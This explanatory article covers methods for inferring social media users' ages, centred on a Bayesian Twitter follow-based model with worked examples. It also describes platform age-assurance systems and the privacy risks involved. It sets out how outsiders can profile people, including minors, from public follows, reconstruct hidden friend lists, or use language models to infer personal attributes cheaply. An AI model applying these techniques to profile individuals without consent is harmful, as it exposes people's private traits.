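# Inferring Age from Social Media Interests and Account Features: Methods, Accuracy and Privacy Risks

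## What it means to infer a user's age

Age inference means estimating a person's age from behaviour, connections or account records, without a face scan or an identity document. Social media companies use it to find children who gave a false birth date, and researchers use it to learn who makes up an online population. A Twitter user who has never posted and has a blank profile still reveals a good deal about their age by following a man who films himself playing Minecraft, a couple of vloggers and two child pop singers. In *Probabilistic Inference of Twitter Users' Age based on What They Follow*, Chamberlain, Humby and Deisenroth (2016) looked for the accounts that best mark each age group. Gaming and vlogging channels were the strongest markers for children under 12, and child singers for 14- and 15-year-olds. For AntVenom, one of the Minecraft players, the model put 40 per cent of its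 weight on a follower being under 12 and 89 per cent on a follower being under 18.

Large services now do something similar every day. YouTube uses an age model in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Brazil, Singapore, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Meta said on 9 November 2026 that it would extend Instagram's system worldwide, according to Daily Pioneer's *Meta expands AI age checks on Instagram to identify teenagers worldwide* (2026).

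### Four ways to establish an age

Age assurance is the umbrella term for all such methods. The UK government's VoCO project developed the term to cover the full range of technical measures a service can use to establish its users' ages. The ISO/IEC standard *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) now defines it as the processes that verify, estimate or infer an age or age range. The methods differ in the evidence they use.

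The weakest evidence is a stated age, meaning the birth date a user types in. Facebook and Instagram turn away anyone who enters an age under 13, but Diwanji (2021), then Meta's vice-president for youth products, acknowledged in *How Do We Know Someone Is Old Enough to Use Our Apps?* that young people often misstate their age. Age verification relies on an authoritative record, such as a photographed passport or a bank's confirmation that the user is an adult. Age estimation uses physical features, usually the face or voice. For instance, the gaming site Roblox requires a video selfie from players who want to chat with others, according to ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026).

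A platform can infer a user's age without asking them for anything. YouTube's model uses the types of videos a user searches for, the categories they have watched and how long the account has existed. The company acts on the result regardless of the birthday on the account.

Companies use these names inconsistently. Google's *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* uses "age estimation" for a model that works from searches and viewing, while OpenAI uses "age prediction". Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ* calls the same system both an age inference model and an age estimation model. Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial defines estimation broadly enough to include some behavioural characteristics, and Biometric Update's *How we talk when we talk about age assurance* says that people still routinely conflate assurance with verification. It is therefore safer to go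 by the evidence a system uses than by its label.

Some systems combine different kinds of evidence. Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026) describes software that reads posts, comments and bios for birthday celebrations and mentions of school grades, which is inference. It also scans photos and videos for visual signs that somebody in them is under age, which is much closer to estimation, even though the user never agreed to a scan. Meta later added a correction saying that the software uses no biometric data and does not identify who is in a photo.

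### What a follow reveals

Methods for inferring age use data on a user's behaviour, connections and account features. Behaviour includes the topics a user looks up, what they like and watch, and when they log in. ABC News gives the example of an account that is inactive during school hours. Connections include friends and the accounts a user follows. Account features are facts about the account itself, such as its creation date or whether a payment card is on file. Discord uses both of these facts, along with the types of server (topic-based chat communities) a user has joined, and says it does not use message content.

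A follow is a subscription to another account's posts. On Twitter, follows are one-way and don't require the agreement or knowledge of the followed account's owner. A Facebook friendship requires both people's consent, and people friend cousins, colleagues and old classmates whose tastes they may not share. Someone who follows a golf channel doesn't know the channel personally, so the most likely explanation is an interest in golf. This is why Chamberlain and colleagues treat Twitter as a network of interests.

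The distinction is not clean, since people also follow their friends. The method therefore uses only accounts that more than ten users of known age follow, which left 103,722 accounts and will have excluded most private individuals. Follows also have an advantage over the older approach of studying how people write, because the median account in the collection of 700 million had posted four tweets, far too little to analyse, and a follow means the same thing in any language.

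Interests track age for two reasons. First, people of similar age tend to go through education, marriage, childbirth, employment and retirement at similar times, and their interests shift accordingly. Second, people's tastes reflect the era in which they formed. In the Twitter study, members of boy bands were among the accounts that best distinguished 25- to 34-year-olds, and Chamberlain and colleagues remark that this group stood out partly for following names that had been more prominent in the past.

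An interest tied to a life stage passes to the next people who reach that stage, but an interest tied to an era stays with the same people as they age. The boy-band followers who were 25 to 34 in 2016, for example, are 35 to 44 today. A list of accounts that indicate age therefore becomes outdated, and Meta (2022) says it has to retrain its model continually. Life stage also matches age only on average, so a 19-year-old with a baby may well follow much the same accounts as parents ten years older.

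### From known ages to a probability

The program that assigns each case to one of several classes is called a classifier. Its makers start with cases whose class they already know and adjust the program until its answers on those cases are mostly right. They then run it on cases whose class they do not know.

For age, the known cases are labelled users, whose ages a classifier's makers take as given. Chamberlain and colleagues had a program search profile descriptions for phrases such as "I am a 22 year old", which found 133,000 active users with almost no human effort. Meta uses human reviewers, who read birthday posts with identifying details removed and label each as written by an adult or a teenager. The company checks its classifier against those labels, and says that collecting enough of them in a new language can take years.

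About 63 per cent of the 133,000 users who stated their age were under 18, because few older users put their age in a profile. A classifier that treated this sample as representative of Twitter would be biased towards classifying users as under 18. Researchers can correct for this with a prior, the share of users they assume to be in each age group before they look at any one user's data. Chamberlain and colleagues built theirs from an American survey and census figures, and it put only 8 per cent of users under 18. That figure is uncertain, because the survey behind the adult part reached just 288 Twitter users and the researchers thought that their prior probably understated the share of young users.

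Each child singer or Minecraft channel on the follow list then raises the probability that the user is a minor, and each evangelist or golf channel lowers it. The resulting probabilities, one for each age group and adding up to 100 per cent, are called the posterior. The posterior describes one user at one moment and can change as new data arrive. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, for example, warns that an account may move into the teenage version of the service after its owner has used the adult one.

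Someone has to decide how high the posterior probability must be to justify treating a user as a child or an adult. Discord assigns an age group only when its confidence is high, and otherwise sends users who want adult features to a selfie or document check. A platform using the same classifier with a different threshold could get quite different results.

### Bands and thresholds

Most systems output an age band, such as 13 to 15 or 18 to 24. Meta's classifier has only two bands, 13 to 17 and 18 or over. The evidence would rarely support anything narrower. In *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) judge it unlikely that behavioural data can easily distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. This is to be expected, since people's tastes change gradually.

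Platforms usually need to know only whether a user is above or below a certain age, and the common thresholds are 13, 16 and 18. Thirteen is the minimum age for Facebook and Instagram in most countries. Australia keeps children under 16 off social media. Instagram users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen their safety settings, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Expands Instagram AI Age Estimation to Teens Worldwide* (2026). Eighteen is the minimum age for pornography, gambling and features such as Facebook Dating. Laws set some of these thresholds and company policies set others.

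An age band is useful only if its edges match the age limit in question. The ten bands in the Twitter study break at 16 and 18, but one covers ages 12 and 13, so it combines children whom Instagram bars with children whom it admits. The public version of the data uses ten-year bands, and the youngest, 10 to 19, spans all three limits (13, 16 and 18). Such bands may suit market research, but they don't help in deciding whether to close a child's account.

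### Who infers, and about whom

A platform that infers its own users' ages can see their searches, viewing time, log-in hours and payment details. A third party, meaning anyone other than the user and the platform, can generally see only what is public. Chamberlain and colleagues had no access to Twitter's logs and could not tell directly who was still using the service, so they counted an account as active if it had tweeted or followed somebody within three months. They still inferred an age for 700 million accounts, which suggests that the lack of internal data is little hindrance to an outsider when follow lists are public.

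Users may also be able to correct a platform's mistake about their age. ChatGPT users whom the system wrongly places under 18 get an email and can correct the error with a selfie or an identity document, where that check is available. An outsider who infers ages from public data doesn't have to tell the people concerned, and they have nowhere to send a correction. The distinction between platforms and outsiders can be unclear because, according to Lueks and colleagues, some providers combine a platform's data with outside sources such as electoral enrolment, school year or email history.

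It also matters whether an age estimate is for a group or a person. Earlier work on Twitter, cited by Chamberlain and colleagues, could estimate only the overall age make-up of an account's followers. That is enough for an advertiser who wants to know whether a brand appeals to young people, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out across a group, though not for an individual. When Chamberlain and colleagues tested their ten-band model on users of known age, it correctly placed at most 41 per cent of the people in any one band. Such a model may describe a group tolerably well and still be a poor basis for deciding what one user may see.

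### Three hard cases

*Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E* (Age Check Certification Scheme, 2025), the Australian trial's report on age inference, splits the process into steps that help with doubtful cases. The steps are to find a fact, bind it to the right person (make sure it is about them), and draw a reasonable conclusion. For example, if a name appears on the electoral roll, the name and address match the user's, and only adults may vote, then the user is probably over 18.

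Estimating a user's age from the date their account was created counts as inference, even though it uses no behavioural data, because the date is an account record that implies an age without stating one. If an account was created 19 years ago, the person who opened it must be at least 19 now, and at least 32 if they respected a minimum age of 13. The current user may be younger, however, because the original owner may have handed the account on. A new account proves very little about age, because adults open accounts every day.

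Next, a friend comments "happy 15th" under a photo. Diwanji lists such messages among the signals Meta uses to train its technology. The comment nearly states an age, and combined with its date it practically gives a date of birth. But the user did not supply it, and a program still has to interpret it. The friend may be joking, congratulating a couple on their anniversary, or greeting the daughter in the photo rather than the mother who posted it. Estimating age from the comment is inference from a connection, and the comment is good evidence when it is meant for the account's owner.

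The hardest case is a parent whose child watches cartoons on the parent's account. Android Authority quotes a Reddit user whose Google account is about 20 years old, who lets relatives' children watch their shows on it and does not want to give YouTube an ID. YouTube says its model weighs many signals and never judges by one kind of content, including Minecraft and Roblox. That may well keep most parents from being misclassified, but the classifier still has only the account's activity to go on, and here that activity comes from two people. An "under 18" result would correctly describe the child who was watching but not the adult who owns the account.

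Whether that is a fault depends on what the platform wants to know. Lueks and colleagues count it as an advantage that inference can run continuously and detect a younger person on an older user's account, which a single check at sign-up cannot do. But the account's adult owner may then have to prove their age to get the adult settings back. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once its owner has verified their age. This spares the adult further trouble, but a child who later borrows the account will go undetected.

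## How followed accounts reveal an age band

The best-documented method for inferring age from follows is the one Chamberlain and colleagues applied to Twitter (now X), in a study released as a preprint in 2016 and published in 2017. Users' tastes have since changed, so the results are out of date, but the paper explains the method in enough detail to redo the calculation for a single user by hand.

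Two of the three authors worked for Starcount, a firm that analyses social media audiences for brands. Clive Humby was its chief data scientist, according to Starcount's *Taming the ‘wild west’*, and had earlier co-founded dunnhumby, the company behind the Tesco Clubcard. PyData, a conference for programmers, lists Benjamin Chamberlain as a data scientist at Starcount and a doctoral student at Imperial College London. The fellowship that helped fund the work was meant to change how companies market on social networks, according to Lab News' *1851 Royal Commission Industrial Fellows announced* (2014). In *A practical guide to conquering social network data*, a talk about Starcount's software, Chamberlain, Donato and Levy-Kramer listed age, country and gender among the things the software might infer about a user.

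This explains some of the paper's choices, though it doesn't make the mathematics wrong. In an earlier draft, *Detecting the Age of Twitter Users*, Chamberlain, Humby and Deisenroth (2016) say that they picked their ten age bands to suit targeted marketing. A marketer loses little if the method puts a 17-year-old in the 18-to-24 band.

### Ages from profile text

Twitter profiles had no public birthday field, but some people put their age in the short free-text description. Twitter limited how much data a program could request, and each request needed an access token, a kind of digital key. The researchers obtained tokens through several consumer apps and built a crawler, a program that downloads records automatically. It spread its requests across the tokens and fetched the descriptions of 700 million accounts.

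A second program searched these for stated ages in English and several other major languages. Early runs also matched people who wrote that they felt like they were 80, so the researchers added rules to exclude such wording. The search pattern accepts only two-digit numbers, so it would miss a child who wrote "I am 9". The "under 12" band is therefore based in practice on users who gave their age as 10 or 11.

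The search produced labels for only 0.02 per cent of the accounts, and some of those descriptions were out of date. Excluding inactive accounts helps, but someone can use Twitter every day and never edit a description written at 15. An old description always makes its owner look too young.

Sloan, Morgan and colleagues (2015), in *Who Tweets?*, ran a similar search on British profiles and found the same skew towards the young. Of the people who gave an age, 93.9 per cent were 35 or younger, whereas nearly two thirds of Twitter users in a 2014 survey were under 35, according to ReviseSociology's *How Old are Twitter Users?* (2016). Sloan and colleagues suggested that older people may be less likely to state their age, or that the survey's older participants were unusually keen on technology.

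### Adding retirees and grandparents

Only about 3,400 of the labelled users were 45 or over, too few to learn much from. A further search for older users found 176,748 who wrote that they were retired and 63,895 who wrote that they had grandchildren, which brought the total to about 374,000 labelled users.

The program had to exclude phrases such as "my grandmother", which describe somebody else, and veterans who had retired from the military and taken civilian jobs. The researchers put every remaining retiree in the band for 65 and over. They split each grandparent equally among the three oldest bands (45 to 54, 55 to 64, and 65 and over), which roughly matches the ages of American grandparents.

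The same approach would have found almost 1.5 million parents, but Chamberlain and colleagues left them out because being a parent shows only that somebody is probably over 18. They also tried guessing age from occupation, but dropped this method because it skewed the sample by education and wealth.

Nearly two thirds of the final labels therefore come from a life stage, such as being retired or a grandparent, rather than a stated age. These labels are imprecise. Some people retire at 55, for example, and the model learns their tastes as those of over-65s. This matters less for telling minors from adults, since few retirees or grandparents are under 18.

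### Removing false labels

Pattern matching mislabelled an Irish opera company as an 11-year-old because its description gave a performance date of 11 January. Another account did belong to a retired insurance agent, but it used software to follow people back automatically, so its follows showed nothing about the agent's interests.

To find such cases, the researchers compared the full model with a version that left out one labelled user. They scored the difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. They flagged a user for inspection if removing them changed the model unusually much, with a cut-off of three median absolute deviations from the median score. The median absolute deviation is the typical distance of a score from the median.

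This process removed 246 accounts, including that of Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, who had correctly described himself as a grandfather but whose followed accounts were unlike those of other grandparents. The researchers also checked 100 randomly chosen users by reading their descriptions and tweets and looking at whom they followed. Chamberlain and colleagues say their training set needs no manual labelling or verification, which fairly describes how they collected the labels, but they did check some users manually.

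The test catches unusual accounts, so it can miss false ages on accounts that look typical. A 16-year-old who claims to be 18 and follows what many 18-year-olds follow would hardly change the model. Chamberlain and colleagues accept this because they reason that a wrong label with little effect does little harm. That is reasonable for one such label, but thousands that err in the same direction could still shift the boundary between two age bands.

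### How the model combines follows

In the language of machine learning, the 103,722 followed accounts that the model uses are its features, the facts about a user from which it works. For each one, it estimates how likely a person in each age band is to follow it. It then combines those estimates with the prior using Bayes' rule:

P(band | follows) ∝ P(band) × P(follows account 1 | band) × P(follows account 2 | band) × …

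The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The model starts with the expected share of users in a band and multiplies it by the probability that someone in that band would follow each account this user follows. It repeats this for all ten bands, then divides each result by the sum of all ten so that the probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that, among people of the same age, following one account makes a person no more or less likely to follow another. Statisticians call this the naive Bayes assumption. It is false here, because a person who follows one Universal theme park is much more likely than others of the same age to follow a second. But more than 100,000 accounts form over five billion pairs, and the researchers judged that modelling them all was impractical. As a result, the model is overconfident, because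 it counts two related follows as two separate pieces of evidence.

### Estimating the probability of a follow

The simplest estimate of how likely users in an age band are to follow an account is the share of labelled users in that band who do. Seven of the 23,982 labelled 16- and 17-year-olds followed the YouTube comedian Olan Rogers, or 29 in 100,000. None of the 7,753 labelled under-12s did, so their estimated probability would be zero. Because the model multiplies the probabilities for the accounts a user follows, that zero would rule out the under-12 band for every follower of Olan Rogers, whatever else they followed.

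The researchers first tried adding a small fixed amount to each count. As their earlier draft explains, this gave absurd results, such as a user with a 50 per cent chance of being under 12 and a 50 per cent chance of being over 65. They blamed the assumption that the figures for every account were equally uncertain, when those for popular accounts rest on far more data. They replaced it with this estimate:

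P(follows account i | band a) = (n_ia + b_ia) / (n_a + b_ia + c_a)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- i is the followed account and a is the age band.
- n_ia is the number of labelled users in band a who follow account i.
- n_a is the number of labelled users in band a.
- b_ia is a number of imaginary users in band a who follow account i. It is proportional to n_a × n_i / K, where n_i is the account's total number of followers on Twitter and K is 700 million, the number of Twitter accounts.
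- c_a is a number of imaginary users in band a who do not follow the account. It is proportional to n_a and is the same for every account.

The imaginary users pull each estimate towards the account's popularity on Twitter as a whole. With no labelled users, the formula would give n_i / (K + n_i) for every band, and following the account would reveal nothing about age. Olan Rogers had about 110,000 followers, or 16 in every 100,000 Twitter accounts. The imaginary users therefore lower the paper's estimate for 16- and 17-year-olds from 29 to 21.9 in 100,000 and raise the estimate for under-12s from zero to 4.3.

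The worked example uses the probabilities Chamberlain and colleagues printed, because the formula doesn't reproduce all of them exactly from the paper's published counts.

### Why the model ignores accounts a user does not follow

The model uses only the accounts a person follows, although not following an account could also be evidence of age. The 700 million accounts had about 50 billion follows between them, or roughly 70 each, so almost every account follows only a tiny fraction of the others. Chamberlain and colleagues concluded that a missing follow carries too little information to justify the extra computing.

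Following Justin Bieber, the most-followed account among the labelled users, reveals more about a user's age than not following him. About 25 per cent of labelled 12- and 13-year-olds followed him, compared with 3 per cent of 35- to 44-year-olds. Following him multiplies the odds of the younger band relative to the older one by nearly eight, while not following him divides them by only 1.3. Not following an account like Olan Rogers's, which fewer than 0.1 per cent of users in any band follow, has almost no effect on the odds.

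The listed accounts that a user doesn't follow may still, taken together, indicate age. Labelled 16- and 17-year-olds followed an average of 28.7 of the listed accounts, compared with 26.0 for 18- to 24-year-olds and 11.2 for over-65s. Following just a few of them therefore suggests that a user is somewhat older than the model estimates.

### The prior

The prior for adults comes from a telephone survey of 1,802 American internet users in November and December 2012. Duggan and Brenner (2013), in *The Demographics of Social Media Users*, reported that 16 per cent of them used Twitter, with use falling from 27 per cent among those aged 18 to 29 to 2 per cent among those aged 65 or over. The survey included no one under 18, so Chamberlain and colleagues filled in the four youngest bands from the American census.

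The resulting prior puts 3 per cent of Twitter users at 16 or 17, 14 per cent at 18 to 24, and 23 per cent in each of the next two bands. The model applied these shares to accounts worldwide, although they describe only American users. The sample was also small, and the figure for ages 18 to 24 represents roughly 44 respondents.

### One profile, eight follows

The researchers illustrate the method with an invented user, @williamockam, whose description gives an age of 22. The account follows 73 others, only eight of which are features in the model. These are a parody of the Harry Potter villain Lord Voldemort, Walt Disney World, the restaurant chain Applebee's, Olan Rogers, and four accounts for Universal's theme parks and their Halloween events.

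For each account, this table gives the number of labelled followers and an estimate of how many people per 100,000 in each age band follow it. It shows the five bands most relevant here.

| Account | Labelled followers | 14–15 | 16–17 | 18–24 | 25–34 | 35–44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lord_Voldemort7 | 273 | 258.0 | 252.3 | 248.6 | 145.9 | 31.9 |
| WaltDisneyWorld | 435 | 441.2 | 377.6 | 267.3 | 233.2 | 194.2 |
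| Applebees | 191 | 176.6 | 150.3 | 129.8 | 137.4 | 226.7 |
| UniStudios | 60 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 49.3 | 48.1 | 11.3 |
| UniversalORL | 65 | 56.6 | 60.5 | 50.7 | 42.0 | 21.1 |
| HorrorNightsORL | 5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 2.0 |
| HorrorNights | 18 | 11.3 | 15.5 | 16.1 | 9.4 | 29.1 |
| OlanRogers | 16 | 10.6 | 21.9 | 19.8 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

Multiplying the eight numbers in a column measures how well the follows fit that age band. Only the ratios between the products matter, so they can be rescaled. If the product for ages 18 to 24 is set at 100, the product for ages 16 and 17 is 122.7. The follows alone are therefore slightly more typical of a 16- or 17-year-old than of someone aged 18 to 24, although the invented user is 22.

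The prior reverses this because it makes the 18-to-24 band nearly five times as common as the 16-to-17 band. Multiplying by the prior gives 100 × 14 = 1,400 for the older band and 122.7 × 3 = 368 for the younger one. Adding the other eight bands brings the total to 2,006, so the probability that the user is aged 18 to 24 is 1,400 / 2,006, or about 70 per cent. The four bands under 18 together come to about 22 per cent, and most of the rest falls on ages 25 to 34.

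Much of that result depends on HorrorNightsORL, the account for Universal's Halloween event in Orlando. It had five labelled followers, although the paper's own minimum was more than ten. Three of them were aged 18 to 24 and one was 16 or 17. Without that account, the calculated probability that the user is under 18 rises from 22 to 47 per cent, and the probability that the user is 18 to 24 is 48 per cent. The smoothing was meant to prevent a few followers from having this much influence, but it did not do so in this example.

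Because the model assumes that follows are independent, the four Universal accounts together multiply the odds of the 18-to-24 band relative to the 35-to-44 band by about 24. All four follows may reflect a single interest in theme parks, which the model has counted four times.

### The same follows with a different prior

The model's age estimate depends partly on its prior, which came from a survey. The model could instead have taken its prior from the 133,000 users who stated their age, which would mean treating them as typical of Twitter users. The eight follows would fit each age band as well as before, but the prior that multiplies that fit would be different, and so would the estimate.

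| Age band | Fit (18–24 = 100) | Survey prior, % | Fit × prior | Posterior, % | Share of disclosers, % | Fit × share | Posterior, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12 | 3.2 | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 5.9 | 19 | 0.3 |
| 12–13 | 11.4 | 2 | 23 | 1.1 | 15.8 | 180 | 3.3 |
| 14–15 | 21.3 | 2 | 43 | 2.1 | 23.1 | 492 | 9.0 |
| 16–17 | 122.7 | 3 | 368 | 18.3 | 18.1 | 2,221 | 40.5 |
| 18–24 | 100 | 14 | 1,400 | 69.8 | 25.2 | 2,520 | 46.0 |
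| 25–34 | 7.3 | 23 | 168 | 8.4 | 7.0 | 51 | 0.9 |
| 35–44 | 0.05 | 23 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 45 and over | below 0.01 | 32 | 0 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Total | | 100 | 2,006 | 100 | 100 | 5,483 | 100 |

The probability that the user is under 18 is now (19 + 180 + 492 + 2,221) / 5,483, or about 53 per cent. By the model's estimate, the user is now more likely to be a minor than an adult, although the user's behaviour has not changed.

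The most likely single band is still 18 to 24, at 46 per cent, so the result depends on how the system chooses an answer. Chamberlain and colleagues assigned each account to its most probable band, which puts @williamockam in 18 to 24 under either prior. A platform that instead totals the bands on each side of 18 and picks the larger total would switch its answer from adult to minor.

The eight follows raise the probability that a user is a minor from 8 to 22 per cent with the survey prior, but lower it from 63 to 53 per cent with the disclosers' ages. They are mainly evidence that the user is neither under 16 nor over 24. In the survey prior, 78 per cent of users are 25 or over, so most of the people ruled out are adults. Among the disclosers, 45 per cent are under 16, so most of the people ruled out are children. Whether a follow is evidence of being a minor therefore depends on the ages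 of the service's users.

The survey prior is clearly better for Twitter as a whole than the prior based on users who disclose their age, because those users are so unrepresentative. But its 8 per cent share for minors could well be too low, since Chamberlain and colleagues did not allow for young people adopting new technology faster. If minors made up about 24 per cent of users, with the mix of ages among minors and among adults unchanged, @williamockam would be as likely to be a minor as an adult. A service full of teenagers would need a different prior, even for a user who followed the same accounts.

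The prior matters less when the evidence is strong. A user who follows thirty child singers and Minecraft players will look like a minor under almost any reasonable prior. The prior matters most for users with few listed follows and for those near an age boundary such as 18, where many decisions are made.

### Which accounts mark each band

The earlier draft lists the five accounts that best indicate each age band, drawn only from English-language accounts with more than 100,000 followers. The weights in the last column appear to be calculated as if all ten bands were equally common, so the survey prior does not affect them.

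| Age band | Examples of the strongest markers | Highest weight on the band, % |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12 | Vloggers, a Minecraft player, a gaming commentator | 40 |
| 12–13 | A child television presenter, child actresses, a girl band | 27 |
| 14–15 | Child singers | 27 |
| 16–17 | Metalcore and electronic bands, a deathcore singer | 30 |
| 18–24 | The rock bands Sum 41 and Papa Roach, the computer game Diablo | 21 |
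| 25–34 | The hip hop duo Insane Clown Posse, boy-band members, an adult film actress | 37 |
| 35–44 | The hip hop artist DJ Spooky, a history channel, a boxer | 45 |
| 45–54 | Evangelists, a Christian women's group, a religious magazine | 36 |
| 55–64 | The same five accounts as for ages 45 to 54 | 39 |
| 65 and over | The political journalist Andrew Neil, a golf channel, a retired cyclist | 48 |

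No single account is a good indicator that a follower is aged 18 to 24. Even the best ones have only about a fifth of their weight in that age range. We Came as Romans, a metalcore band, is among the top five accounts for ages 18 to 24, but 28 per cent of its weight is on ages 16 and 17, and 68 per cent is on under-18s as a whole. Musical taste does not change abruptly at 18. Children under 14 and people over 65 have more distinctive tastes, so follows separate them from young adults much more easily than they separate a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

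The identical lists for ages 45 to 54 and 55 to 64 seem to result from how the accounts were labelled. Grandparents supply more than 90 per cent of the labels in each band, and each grandparent counted equally in both, so the model had very little data on how 50-year-olds differ from 60-year-olds. Chamberlain and colleagues interpret the lists as showing that people in these bands are interested in religion, but they may show only that many people who call themselves grandparents on Twitter are religious.

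### Working across languages and without posts

Most earlier attempts to infer the age of Twitter users analysed their writing. One model needed people to label users by hand and could handle only users who had written more than ten tweets in Dutch. Its makers found that it worked well for young people, but writing styles become hard to tell apart after about age 30. Developers would have to rebuild such a model for each new language.

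Inferring age from the accounts a user follows avoids most language-specific work. Language matters only when the program searches profiles for stated ages. After that, the model uses only the follows themselves, so a follow of Justin Bieber counts the same whether the user writes in Portuguese or Japanese. Popular accounts have followers in many countries, which lets the model apply what it has learned from one language group to another. Other researchers had tried to infer age from first names, but many Twitter users don't give their real name, and the age a name suggests depends on the country of birth.

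The transfer has limits because the model includes only accounts that labelled users follow, and nearly all those users wrote their profiles in one of a few major languages. Someone in Japan who follows only local celebrities may follow few or none of the included accounts. If they follow none, the model returns the prior. The total of 700 million counts every account that received an age band, including any for which the follows contributed little or nothing.

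The method also works for people who rarely or never post, and Starcount saw commercial value in this group. In the company's *The Lady and the Data*, chief executive Edwina Dunn says the firm measures "the quiet majority", people who share few opinions but whose behaviour reveals their interests.

People outside research groups can also infer age this way. A developer writing in Towards Data Science's *Twitter demographics* built a similar classifier from about 7,000 users who had tweeted their age on their birthday. Chamberlain and colleagues say their method would work for any other attribute that some users state in their profiles. The search would look for different phrases, but the later steps would be the same.

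## Other evidence of age and the systems that use it

The follow-based method needs only lists of followed accounts and some users whose ages are known. Researchers have applied the same reasoning to likes, friendships and writing. Platforms can add records that outsiders can't see, such as how long a person pauses over a post.

### Likes and engagement

A like reveals an interest much as a follow does. The best-known study of likes is *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior*, by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013). More than 58,000 Facebook users volunteered their age, other personal details, and their Likes for things such as bands, films and brands.

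The researchers made a table with a row for each user and a column for each thing liked. They compressed it to 100 numbers per user, combining Likes that tended to occur together. They then used linear regression to estimate age as a weighted sum of those numbers. The estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with users' real ages, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. Likes therefore accounted for a little over half of the variation in age.

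The compression also reduces the double counting that affected @williamockam. Four Likes for theme parks would mostly raise the same few numbers, so they would not count as four independent pieces of evidence.

Instagram now uses this kind of evidence, including the posts that people like, comment on or linger over, according to ABC News. Lingering gives a platform plenty of evidence even about people who never like anything, because it requires no deliberate act. When Meta was preparing its "adult classifier" for Instagram, product director Allison Hartnett said the software would use the accounts a person follows and the content they regularly interact with, according to PhoneArena. It would disregard an adult age stated in the person's profile.

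### Topics

A model can also group followed accounts by subject and use only the subjects. In *Mining User Interests to Predict Perceived Psycho-Demographic Traits on Twitter*, Volkova, Bachrach and Van Durme tested this on North American accounts. Twitter's "Who to Follow" page sorted popular accounts into 26 categories, such as music, gaming and news. The researchers measured a user's interest in a category as its share of the categorised accounts the user followed. Of the 5,000 users they sampled, 871 followed no categorised account, which left 4,129.

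The age groups differed as expected. Music made up 32 per cent of the categorised follows of the average user aged 25 or under, compared with 20 per cent for older users. News made up 3 per cent for the younger group and 6 per cent for the older. Following humour, gaming and sport accounts suggested a younger user, and following family, technology and business accounts suggested an older one.

These differences were too small to assign individuals to an age group reliably. Given one user from each group, the model correctly identified the older one 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A model that used the words in people's tweets did no better on the same users, although an earlier text model had reached 66 per cent.

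One likely reason is that broad categories discard useful detail. A child singer and the hip hop artist DJ Spooky both count as music, though Chamberlain and colleagues found that their followers are decades apart in age. The age labels were also poor. Volkova and colleagues paid crowd workers to estimate each user's age from their profile. The workers' agreement was only 0.37, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. The model was therefore trained to predict strangers' impressions, and the study doesn't show how well topics predict real ages.

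YouTube is the clearest current example of a platform that uses topics to infer age, since its model considers the categories of video a person has watched. It probably has much better data than the Twitter study "Who to Follow", which had only 48 accounts in its news category. A regular viewer watches hundreds of videos, and YouTube knows the subject of each one.

### Friends

Schools group children by year of birth, so most of a 14-year-old's friends are about 14. Adults' friends vary more in age, but many people stay connected to old classmates. If several of a user's friends show their birth year, the user's own is fairly easy to guess.

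*Estimating Age Privacy Leakage in Online Social Networks* (Dey, Tang and colleagues, 2012) used data from more than a million Facebook users in New York City to test whether people's birth years could be estimated from those of their friends. The program also used friends of friends and more distant connections, so it could estimate ages even for people whose friends had not revealed their birth years. For most users, the estimate was off by only a few years.

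Hiding a friend list didn't prevent this. Facebook friendships are mutual, so a user who hides their list still appears on the lists of friends who don't. The program could use those public lists to reconstruct part of the hidden one, so a user's privacy depended on their friends' settings.

Friends' posts can also be evidence of age, but they are slow to collect. Barberá (2016) notes in *Less is more?* that gathering the text of everyone connected to a Twitter user takes thousands of data requests, which makes the approach impractical for more than a few hundred users. A platform doesn't have this limit because it already holds those posts.

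Instagram considers who a user's friends are, and Social Media Today reports that Meta's systems look at both the accounts a person follows and the accounts that follow them. Under its August 2026 settlement with US states, Meta will also check the ages of a user's friends after removing that user for being under 13, according to ABC News. Checking friends is a sensible way to find children, since an 11-year-old on Instagram probably has classmates there too. It also means that Meta can check a child's account because of something a friend did.

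### Writing, and language models that read it

What people write about and how they write both vary with age. The Dutch model that worked poorly after about age 30 comes from *"How Old Do You Think I Am?"* (Nguyen, Gravel and colleagues, 2013). The study found that younger Twitter users wrote more about themselves and more often stretched words for emphasis, as in "niiice", while older users wrote longer tweets and included more links. Most of the change happened at young ages. The model guessed the users' ages better than people did, but both had trouble with older users.

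Barberá predicted the ages of a large set of American users from the words in their tweets and from the accounts they followed, sorting them into the bands 18 to 25, 26 to 40 and over 40. Words gave the right band for 68.4 per cent of users and followed accounts for 64.3 per cent, while always choosing the most common band would have been right for 37.2 per cent. Combining words and followed accounts with emoji and profile descriptions raised the figure only to 69.1 per cent, so writing and followed accounts evidently carry much of the same information about age.

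Such models count words, and each must learn from thousands of labelled users. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can read and reason about a person's posts without such training. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Beyond Memorization*. One of their examples is a comment about watching *Twin Peaks* after coming home from school. The writer gives no age, but the series first aired in 1990, which suggests roughly when the writer was at school.

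In one study, researchers collected 520 real Reddit profiles and asked language models to infer eight personal attributes from the comments, including age, sex, location and income. GPT-4, the best model at the time, got about 85 per cent of the attributes right with its first guess and 95 per cent with three guesses. These figures cover all eight attributes, and age was harder to infer than some of the others. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human investigators and took about 1/240 of the time.

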